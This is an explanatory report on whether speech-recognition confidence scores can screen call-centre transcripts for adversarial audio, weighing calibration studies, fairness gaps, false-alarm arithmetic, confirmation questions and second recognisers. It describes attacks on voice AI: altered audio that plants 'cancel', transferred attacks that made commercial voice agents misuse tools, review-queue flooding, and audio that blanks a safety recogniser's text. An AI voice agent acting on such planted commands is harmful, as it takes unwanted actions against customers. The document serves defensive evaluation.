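Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether confidence scores help people correct transcripts. Thirty-six native German speakers each corrected three Whisper transcripts with word error rates of about 6%. One transcript had no highlighting. Another had wavy red lines under the words with the lowest scores, about 4% of the total. The third had wavy red lines under 13 to 21% of the words.

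Highlighting made no significant difference to how much participants reduced the word error rate. They reduced it by 47% without highlighting, 48% with a little and 45% with a lot. With a little highlighting, the odds that they edited an error were 2.64 times as high if the error was highlighted. With a lot, the odds were only 1.31 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that moderate highlighting drew attention to the marked words. Participants may have corrected fewer of the other errors as a result, since the overall improvement stayed the same. But words with very low scores may also be the most obviously wrong, in which case participants would have corrected many of them without the highlighting. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while.

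The participants had to make their corrections while the recording played and couldn't replay any of it. The researchers set these limits so that differences in how hard people tried wouldn't obscure the effect of highlighting. The shop's staff could replay the doubtful word in a flagged call, so the study doesn't settle whether flags would help them.

### One number instead of a distribution

DistriBlock calculates its measures from the probability of every token at every step. Deepgram returns one confidence score for each word and doesn't report the second most likely word. If that score is the top probability, a customer who sees 0.55 can't tell whether a single alternative such as "check" has most of the remaining probability or thousands of tokens share it.

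In DistriBlock's tests, losing this information mattered little on average, since the top probability detected attacks nearly as well as entropy. But a commercial score may not be the top probability. Kuhn and colleagues describe other methods, such as rescaling the probabilities or training a second network to predict whether each word is right. A network trained to recognise ordinary mistakes could score adversarial audio quite differently.

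Word scores can also leave out steps that DistriBlock includes. Laptev and Ginsburg's scores for frame-by-frame recognisers exclude blank frames, which add no character to the text. If an attack causes uncertainty mainly in those frames, DistriBlock's mean entropy over the recording rises but no word's score falls.

Whisper's token probabilities have the opposite problem, because they can make a word look doubtful when it isn't. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that Whisper splits a spoken word's probability among the different ways it can write the word, for example with or without a capital letter. If "Cancel" has a probability of 0.50 and "cancel" has 0.45, the score is only 0.50, although the spoken word's total probability is 0.95.

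Testing a commercial confidence score on adversarial audio would not be difficult. The Kenansville study and the later study of internet calls both sent altered recordings to Google's service, and would only have had to record its confidence scores as well.

### Who gets low scores

Background noise makes it harder to tell right words from wrong ones by their confidence scores, but this is difficult even in fairly clear speech. Huo and colleagues tested Whisper at 29 noise levels, from noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech to noise 18 decibels louder. At the quiet end, a confidence threshold set to make the two error rates equal flagged about 25% of the correct tokens and missed about 25% of the wrong ones. When the noise was at least 5 decibels louder than the speech, both rates averaged 28.8%.

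Huo and colleagues then trained a correction that lowers scores it identifies as too high. In loud noise, it cut the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036, but the equal error rate fell only to 27.8%. The scores matched actual accuracy more closely on average but were not much better at picking out mistakes. For one recogniser in *ASR and Emotional Speech* (2023), calibration even narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong words. The study also found that scores varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance.

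The largest measurement of differences between groups of speakers comes from Amazon. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) analysed about 4.5 million hours of speech to a voice assistant. They had no demographic data on individual users, so they looked for ZIP codes where at least 75% of the residents belonged to the same census category. One category, which they don't name, had 431 such ZIP codes, and average confidence there was 11.7% below the overall average.

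If the overall average were 0.90, the average in these ZIP codes would be about 0.79. A rule that sent every call scoring below 0.80 to a person would then flag a typical caller from these places but not one from elsewhere. Dheram and colleagues chose this category because it had the largest gap, so other groups would show smaller differences. They found no significant difference in what people asked the assistant to do.

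The lower scores did reflect worse recognition. On a smaller set of transcribed recordings, the word error rate was 41.7% higher for speakers from the 431 ZIP codes. People also found their speech harder to transcribe. Three transcribers working separately produced three different texts for 26.2% of these speakers' recordings, compared with 16.9% of everyone else's. If a company sent low-scoring calls to its staff, they might therefore mishear this group more often too.

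Illness can lower scores too. *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data* (Soroski, da Cunha Vasco and colleagues, 2022) used Google's service to transcribe speech from 72 memory clinic patients, most of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and 77 healthy volunteers. When both groups read the same paragraph aloud, the average confidence was 0.91 for patients and 0.94 for volunteers. The patients were about six years older on average, which may explain part of the difference.

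The groups' average scores differed by only 0.03, but a threshold could flag a much larger share of patients than volunteers because it flags only the lowest scores. The standard deviation was 0.07 for patients and 0.05 for volunteers. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.80 would flag about 6% of patients and 0.3% of volunteers. Real scores can't exceed 1 and are usually skewed, so these percentages are only illustrative.

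But unfamiliar speech doesn't always get low scores. In Hernandez and colleagues' study, the recogniser got 10.8% of the words wrong for speakers with mild to moderate dysarthria, yet even the less confident group of these speakers' sentences had an average confidence of 0.954. Some callers may therefore face needless checks because their scores are low, while others may get high scores for words they never said.

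### Tsallis entropy

Laptev and Ginsburg designed their confidence scores for recognisers that give nearly every word a probability close to 1. Their preferred score uses Tsallis entropy, a variant of ordinary entropy with an adjustable exponent α:

*T*(*p*) = (*p*₁ᵅ + *p*₂ᵅ + … + *p*ᵥᵅ − 1) / (1 − α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. The best value in their tests was 1/3, which means taking the cube root of each probability. This raises small probabilities much more than large ones (0.001 becomes 0.1, but 0.95 becomes only 0.98), so the less likely tokens count for more.

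Tsallis entropy can be converted to a confidence score in the same way as ordinary entropy. The recommended version adds an exponential step, which raises *e* to the power of minus the entropy and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the effect on two words, assuming a vocabulary of four tokens. The top token has a probability of 0.999 for one word and 0.95 for the other, and the remaining three tokens share the rest equally.

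| Score | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.999 | 0.950 |
| Ordinary entropy | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Tsallis entropy | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Tsallis entropy with exponential step | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The scores are now far enough apart to make choosing a threshold easier, but they no longer work as probabilities. In one of Laptev and Ginsburg's tests, the exponential step raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.29. It left the AUROC unchanged at 0.859 because it stretches the scale without changing how the words rank by confidence. Any improvement in finding errors must therefore come from the exponent and from how the method combines the scores within a word. Laptev and Ginsburg recommend using the minimum score.

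Laptev and Ginsburg base their claim of an up to fourfold improvement over the top probability on the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure gives more weight to rare errors than the AUROC does. On the harder of two sets of audiobook recordings, it rose from 0.324 to 0.470 for one recogniser, while the AUROC rose only from 0.847 to 0.880.

The method was also tested on loud noise without speech, for which the recognisers output about 0.4 words per second. At a threshold that rejected 5% of correct words in ordinary speech, the method removed 38 to 39% of these words. This could help a phone line ignore background noise, but the test didn't include adversarial audio.

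In 2026, Peng and colleagues used Tsallis entropy as the baseline for their own error detectors, which are small networks that take the recogniser's internal data as input. They set the thresholds so that both methods had almost the same false positive rate on each kind of speech.

| Speech | False positive rate | Recall, Tsallis entropy | Recall, trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accented English | 1.1% | 13% | 39% |
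| Financial calls | 4.0% | 24% | 58% |
| Financial calls with added damage | 9.7% | 42% | 52% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the low recall on clean recordings to a recogniser that is "confidently wrong" about accents and specialist terms. That may be part of the reason, but the false positive rates also differ between the rows, and a stricter threshold finds fewer errors in any kind of speech. The comparison may also understate how well Tsallis entropy can detect errors, because their baseline averaged the token scores in each word. In Laptev and Ginsburg's tests on a similar type of recogniser, using the minimum instead raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.326 to 0.472.

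The trained detectors also had an advantage because they were trained on the same kinds of speech as in the table. Of four other collections, they did better than Tsallis entropy on three and much worse on the fourth, where their recall was 44% compared with 75% for Tsallis entropy.

Even the lowest false positive rate in the table is high for a phone line, because it applies to each word. If 1.1% of correct words get a false flag and the flags fall at random, about 11% of correctly transcribed ten-word requests would contain at least one false flag. At that setting, Tsallis entropy still missed 87% of the wrong words in accented speech.

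## A confidence gate in a call centre

A confidence gate is a rule that lets a phone system act on a transcript only if the confidence score is high enough. Call centres already use such gates to catch ordinary transcription errors, so using one to screen for adversarial audio as well would cost little to set up. But attacks are probably so rare that even a good detector would raise more than 100 false alarms for every attack it caught. Asking callers to confirm risky actions, whatever the score, would probably protect honest customers better.

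### From speech to action

When a caller says "please check my order", the recogniser returns a transcript and a score. The phone software can then accept the request, ask the caller to repeat or confirm it, or transfer the call to a person.

VoiceXML 2.0, a language for programming phone menus published by the web standards body W3C, has included rules for handling low-confidence results since the early 2000s. By default, a VoiceXML system rejects any result with a confidence below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats it as speech it couldn't match. One example in the specification adds a higher threshold of 0.7, below which the system asks the caller to confirm the result. The system also counts failures, so a developer can have it transfer the caller after the third one. The specification lets each platform define exactly what a score means.

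Current products work in much the same way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2022), gives the example of a banking line that asks for the name on an account. If the confidence score for "Michelle" is moderate, the software asks "Did you mean Michelle?" If the score is low, it asks the caller to say the name again.

Some call flows use a different score, the confidence that the software has understood the caller's intent. AWS's *Amazon Connect now supports branching of flows based on Lex confidence scores* (2022) describes flows that use this score to choose between self-service, further questions and a transfer. If the software works out the intent from the text alone, the score gives no protection against a false transcript, because "Please cancel my order" is equally clear whether the caller said "cancel" or an attack inserted it.

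Whether a gate stops an utterance also depends on how it uses the word scores. Deepgram suggests sending a call-centre utterance to a person if any word scores below a threshold, and finds that about 0.65 works well for detecting errors. This rule would stop the earlier ten-word request, in which nine words score 0.98 and "cancel" scores 0.55. Deepgram's other method, which adapts to difficult audio, would let the request through. This method estimates the number of errors by multiplying the word count by one minus the mean confidence, then flags that many of the lowest-scoring words. Here the estimate is 10 × (1 − 0.937) = 0.63, which Deepgram's sample code rounds down to zero, so the method flags no words.

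### Checking after the call

A live gate has to decide within a second or so. *Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks results after the call, when slower methods are practical. An AI caller phones health insurers to find out what a patient's plan covers and records details such as the insurance agent's name and a reference number. A second program then approves each detail or sends it to a human reviewer.

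The study used 9,456 calls from 2024. The live system got 10.8% of agent names, 12.9% of reference numbers and 9.8% of group numbers wrong. The next table converts the reported precision and recall of four checking methods into counts for 1,000 agent names, assuming 108 were wrong.

| Checking method | Approved automatically | Wrong names approved | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 969 | 78 | 31 |
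| Gemini 1.5, judging the recorded name | 790 | 35 | 210 |
| XGBoost, a statistical classifier | 617 | 27 | 383 |
| Gemini 1.5, extracting the name again | 435 | 10 | 565 |

The trained GPT-3.5 had the best combined score for precision and recall, yet it approved 78 of the 108 wrong names. The most cautious method approved only ten of them but sent more than half of all names to people. The company's full system includes further checks and is more precise than any single method in the table.

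Qamar and colleagues trace many wrong approvals to transcript errors. If the recogniser writes "Rina" for "Sabrina", the live system records "Rina", and a program that reads the same transcript finds nothing wrong. A planted "cancel" could pass the same way. Supplying ten alternative transcripts instead of one improved the extraction of details, and might also reveal an attack if "check" appeared among them. The researchers also had Gemini listen to the recordings directly, but it approved only 12% of the correct agent names. These were 2024 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

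Checking afterwards suits information that nobody uses until later. The shop could reinstate a cancelled order the next morning if the goods were still in stock, but a bank might not be able to recover a transfer.

### More than 100 false alarms per attack

Suppose a company's phone line handles 100,000 caller turns a day, where a turn is one stretch of speech by the caller. Ten of the turns are adversarial. The gate has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. These rates are better than most of the experiments suggest.

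The gate catches nine attacks and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 ordinary turns, or about 1,000. Only nine of the 1,009 flags are real, which is 0.9%. In general, if *π* is the share of turns that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

If a person takes 30 seconds to review each flag, the day's flags take 8.4 hours. More than 1% of honest callers are flagged, because a call has many turns. If each call has 20 turns and the flags are independent, an honest caller has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of getting at least one flag. That is about 900 of the day's 5,000 calls.

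In practice, flags are unlikely to be independent, since a bad line or an unfamiliar accent affects the whole call. In the extreme case, all the flags would fall on 1% of callers, and the gate would stop them every time they spoke.

The next table repeats the calculation with other rates. The fourth row uses DistriBlock's results at its published thresholds, against targeted attacks that were not designed to evade it. The last row describes a detector that does no better than guessing, which is how DistriBlock performed against some attacks designed to evade it.

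| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Review time | Honest calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.4 hours | 18% |
| 50% | 1% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 8.4 hours | 18% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 4.8% | 0.9 hours | 2% |
| 99.4% | 12% | 9.9 | 12,000 | 0.08% | 100 hours | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 8.3 hours | 18% |

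The reviewer's workload depends almost entirely on the gate's false positive rate. At the same false positive rate, a gate that catches 90% of attacks gives the reviewer about as much work as one that catches almost none, so a full queue isn't evidence that the gate works.

If a detector caught 90% of attacks, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or nine false alarms a day, for half of its flags to be real. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 33,000 ordinary turns without a flag. The original DistriBlock tests used 400 ordinary recordings.

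Ten attacks a day is also a high estimate. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres, found that one in every 756 contact-centre calls was fraudulent by the end of 2023, according to Biometric Update. At that rate, 5,000 calls would include six or seven fraudulent calls of any kind. If only one turn a day were adversarial, the gate would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each attack it caught.

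Many of these false alarms would still be useful, because the flagged turns would contain ordinary transcription mistakes. In Kuhn and colleagues' test of nine recognisers, about half of the flagged words were wrong, although the test used different thresholds. A gate can therefore be worth having as a check on accuracy even if it almost never stops an attack.

### What a reviewer can hear

A reviewer who plays the recording hears "check" but sees "cancel" on the screen. In the listening test from *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), five people each correctly identified the words in all 66 altered clips. In the Kenansville test, conducted over a real phone call, more than nine in ten listeners also understood the altered words.

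The reviewer can save the order by correcting "cancel" to "check", even without knowing that adversarial audio exists. But the correction looks the same as one for an ordinary mishearing, so the nine attacks could go unnoticed among the day's other mistakes. To find them, the company would have to search the corrections for signs of tampering, such as the same false word in several calls from one number.

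A reviewer who sees only text has much less information. The sentence "please cancel my order" is plausible, and a low score for "cancel" shows that the word is doubtful but not what the caller actually said. The reviewer could check the customer's account for clues or ring the customer back, but either would take longer than 30 seconds. Even when people can hear the audio, highlighting doubtful words may not help much, since it made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the correction study.

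A live transfer works differently because the member of staff can ask what the customer wants. This does not help if the screen already shows "customer wants to cancel" and the member of staff processes the request without asking.

### When asking again helps

Repeating a question costs less than transferring the caller and often fixes ordinary errors. Peng and colleagues' system matched each question to the likely cause of the problem. If the sound was bad, it asked the caller to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If a word was unfamiliar, it asked for an explanation or a spelling.

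On noisy recordings of financial calls, up to three rounds of questions cut the word error rate from 17.6% to 12.1%. On Indian-accented English, the rate fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, or to 5.2% when the replies were in the same accent. On clean recordings of newspaper text read aloud, questions did no better than a language model that corrected the transcript without asking any.

A language model played the callers in these tests, and a speech synthesiser spoke their replies. Making the simulated callers vague and impatient didn't significantly change how well the system carried out their requests, but real people might hang up. Most of the remaining loss came from utterances whose mistakes the detectors had missed completely, because the system asked the caller nothing about them. The detectors could also miss an attack with a high confidence score, and the system would then not ask about it.

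Whether repeating the question stops an attack depends on who controls the audio. Suppose a malicious calling app alters an honest customer's speech. When the customer says "check my order" again, the timing and tone differ slightly, so the app has to compute a new alteration while the customer is speaking. Repeating the question would probably defeat the targeted attacks described earlier, because they were computed in advance.

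An attacker who calls and plays prepared recordings can play the same file again on the second attempt. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested whether altered speech still causes errors after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a smartphone. Its recogniser got 78% of the words wrong in the altered recordings, compared with 7% in unaltered speech recorded the same way. The test used 100 utterances indoors and didn't include a phone call.

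Repeated attempts also weaken the gate. If it catches 90% of attacks and allows three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The same file would probably score similarly each time, which would lower that chance. But a phone line distorts each playback slightly differently, and a caller who hangs up and rings again starts with a new failure count.

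Attackers may learn how a gate behaves before they try to get past it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* describes, citing Pindrop, bots that call automated phone lines to map the menus and find out which prompts trigger security checks. Attackers could use the same method to find out which recordings make the system ask the caller to repeat themselves.

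### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also overload the people who review flagged turns. A hundred calls, each with 20 turns of noisy or mumbled speech, would add 2,000 flags and almost 17 hours of review, tripling the day's work.

Reality Defender, which sells detectors for synthetic voices, has warned about automated callers that use up a call centre's capacity, according to *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026). *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested a similar threat in simulated bank, IT support and delivery call centres, where an AI attacker tried to waste the voice agents' time with pointless or irrelevant requests. Restricting the agents' access to customer records stopped attackers from bypassing identity checks and extracting private data, but not from wasting resources.

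A company can limit the damage by sending each call to a person no more than once. The 100 calls would then add 100 flags, or 50 minutes of work. The company also has to decide what happens when the queue is full. If the software accepts unchecked requests, an attacker can flood the line and then send the altered recording. If it refuses risky requests until someone is free, the orders are safer but honest customers have to wait.

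### When a vendor changes the scores

A threshold can stop working even if neither the callers nor the attackers change. According to AWS's *nluIntentConfidence*, the intent score is relative and may change as Amazon improves the service.

tianpan.co's *The Transcription Confidence Score Your Agent Trusted After the Vendor's Recalibration* illustrates the danger with an unsourced story about a company whose gate accepts transcripts scoring above 0.85. An update raises the vendor's scores by about 15 percentage points without making the transcripts more accurate. Transcripts that used to go to a person now pass, and the company sends money to the wrong people.

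Scores can also drift down. If an update raised the false positive rate in the earlier example from 1% to 3%, the gate would raise 3,000 false alarms a day, which would take 25 hours to review. It would also flag 46% of legitimate 20-turn calls at least once.

A change in the daily number of flags is a simple warning. If about 1,000 is normal and turns are independent, chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 60 or so, so a day with 700 flags would stand out. But the count doesn't show whether the vendor has changed the recogniser or the callers have changed. The company could check for a change in the recogniser by running a fixed set of recordings with correct transcripts through it after each update.

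A fixed set of altered recordings would be less useful. Attacks usually work on only one recogniser, so an update may stop the old attacks from working without making the gate any better at detecting new ones. The company would have to create new attacks to measure the detection rate again, and most customers of a speech service don't have the access or expertise to do that.

### Confirming every risky action

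Instead of relying on the score, the shop could always ask "Do you want to cancel your order?" before cancelling an order. Suppose 2% of the 100,000 turns request something hard to undo, and each confirmation takes five seconds. The confirmations would take 2.8 hours of callers' time and no staff time, compared with 8.4 hours of review for the gate.

If all ten attacks were aimed at such actions and nine in ten honest callers noticed the wrong question and said no, confirmation would stop nine attacks. The gate also stops nine under the original assumptions, but it stops fewer if the attacker raises the recogniser's confidence. Confirmation would still stop nine in that case, because the system asks the question regardless of the score.

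Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a rule for when a voice agent should act and when it should ask. Let *p* be the probability that the action is what an authorised person wanted, *G* the benefit of a correct action, *C* the cost of a wrong one and *κ* the effort of answering a question. Acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Asking is worth *G* − *κ*, provided that the question always settles the matter. Acting is therefore at least as good as asking if

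*p* ≥ 1 − *κ* / (*G* + *C*).

With *G* = 1 and *κ* = 0.3, a reversible action with a loss of 1 if wrong needs a probability of at least 0.85, while an irreversible one with a loss of 10 needs 0.97. Callers sometimes mishear questions or give vague answers. If a question settles the matter only 80% of the time, and doing nothing in the remaining cases causes no loss, the thresholds fall to 0.75 and 0.95.

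A planted "cancel" with a confidence score of 0.98 would pass all of these thresholds if the software used the score as *p*. Latif and colleagues argue that using the score this way is a mistake, because a correct transcript is only one condition for acting. The speech must also be meant for the system, and the speaker must be allowed to make the request. The probability that all three conditions hold can't exceed the probability of any one of them. If the system estimates only a 95% probability that the speaker is the account holder, *p* is at most 0.95. Under the stricter threshold of 0.97, the system must then ask before any irreversible action, however high the confidence score is.

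In their tests on recorded speech, leaving risk out of the decision led to five times as many serious errors. A separate decision step cut the share of overheard speech that the system acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%, while the system still carried out 83% to 85% of valid requests. The recordings came from public benchmarks, including one made with smart glasses. The study didn't test adversarial audio.

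Developers already use simpler versions of this rule. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, instructs the agents to clear up ambiguity before an irreversible operation but not before a simple lookup. Acting first may sometimes be better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) found that asking isn't always efficient when users can easily correct an action afterwards. It tested question answering and household task planning, but the shop could apply the idea by texting the customer and waiting an hour before cancelling the order.

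The answer to a confirmation question is also speech, so an attacker who can turn "check" into "cancel" might also turn "no" into "yes". VoiceXML allows callers to answer with the keypad, where by default 1 means yes and 2 means no. A key press doesn't go through the speech recogniser, although an attacker with full control of the line could imitate the tones. A text message to the customer's registered number would avoid the phone line.

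Asking the caller to confirm a request fails if the caller is the attacker, who will say yes. On a fully automated line, an attacker has little reason to disguise "cancel" as "check", since saying "cancel" would also work. The disguise would matter mainly if someone might listen to the recording later, or if the altered sound contained a command that the system would refuse in plain speech. To defend against an attacker who is the caller, the system has to limit what the caller may do and reliably check the caller's identity.

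### A second recogniser

A second recogniser can catch an attack that the first transcribes with complete confidence, because the targeted attacks in Pizarro and colleagues' tests rarely transferred from one recogniser to another. If one recogniser outputs "cancel" and the other outputs "check", the software can ask the caller which is right.

Comparing the full transcripts would cause too many false alarms. If one recogniser gets 6% of words wrong and the other 8%, and their errors are independent, at least one makes a mistake in 77% of ten-word requests. In practice, both tend to make errors in the same difficult places, so the true figure would be lower, but still far too high. It is better to compare only the action that each transcript calls for and ignore differences such as "my order" and "the order".

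Latif and colleagues propose an agreement score that works with any number of tools. It is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the tools' votes to the logarithm of the number of tools. The score is 0 if two recognisers disagree and 0.42 if two out of three agree. A low score makes the agent ask a question even if each recogniser is confident. In their simulations, weighting each tool's vote by its reliability raised the share of correctly understood requests from 83.5% to 88.9%, though they haven't confirmed this on recorded speech.

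The two recognisers should have little in common. Chen and colleagues made attack recordings using freely available audio-language models and sent them to commercial voice agents. One agent had the same component for processing sound as the model used to make the attack, but a different language model. The attacks still succeeded more than 37% of the time for every type of misbehaviour except delivering phishing messages. Two products from different companies may therefore offer less protection than they appear to if both are based on the same open model.

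Running a second recogniser on every turn roughly doubles the cost of transcription. On the earlier figures, using it only for risky requests would mean running it on 2,000 turns a day instead of 100,000. An attacker who knew about both recognisers could try to fool them together, but this would probably be harder than fooling one.

### Cloned voices

A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. It can deceive a company about who is calling without causing a transcription error. If a fraudster makes a clone say "change my delivery address", the recogniser should transcribe those words correctly and with high confidence. Synthetic speech can even be clearer than a real caller on a bad line, so a confidence gate might let the clone through and stop the real customer.

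TransUnion's *When 'Verified' Isn't Safe* describes a wider pattern of phone fraud in which criminals use stolen personal data, behave like ordinary customers and pass the identity checks. They then make routine requests, such as a password reset or a change of contact details. The recogniser's confidence score doesn't help detect this fraud, because the transcript is correct. A second recogniser would produce the same transcript, and the caller would confirm every action.

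Detecting cloned voices requires a different test that examines the sound for signs of synthesis. Even a perfect test wouldn't show whether the call is fraudulent. Pindrop's *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) notes that not all synthetic voices or replayed recordings are malicious. People who can't speak may use a synthetic voice, for example, and some customers have software make calls for them.

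### Attacks on live phone systems

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a criminal using adversarial audio against a company's live phone line. The Kenansville study sent altered speech over a real mobile network, and Liu and colleagues attacked Google's recogniser through internet calling services, but neither targeted a working call centre.

Chen and colleagues attacked two of the commercial voice agents with recordings made on freely available versions of the same models. The altered audio caused the agents to misuse their tools, the functions they use to take actions, in 58% and 65% of trials. The researchers used only recordings that had already worked on the freely available versions, and they sent the files through developer interfaces, not a telephone network.

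In November 2026, the security company Check Point warned that banks, insurers and retailers were adopting phone bots exposed to such attacks. The warning, reported in IT Finanzmagazin's *Ton als Cyberwaffe* (2026), draws on laboratory research and appears alongside a description of Check Point's own audio checks. According to Check Point, bots that respond directly to sound remove the one place where text-based safeguards could work. They would also leave no transcript confidence score to check. If a company adds a separate recogniser to produce text for a safety check, an attack can blank that text while the bot still receives the original audio.

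The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. After a successful attack, the transcript would look ordinary and the customer would insist on having said something else, which a call centre would probably record as a recognition error. The company could detect the attack only by keeping the audio and having someone listen to it. Criminals may also have had little need for adversarial audio. Altering a recording to fool a particular recogniser takes technical skill, while stolen personal data and a convincing voice already get callers past many identity checks.
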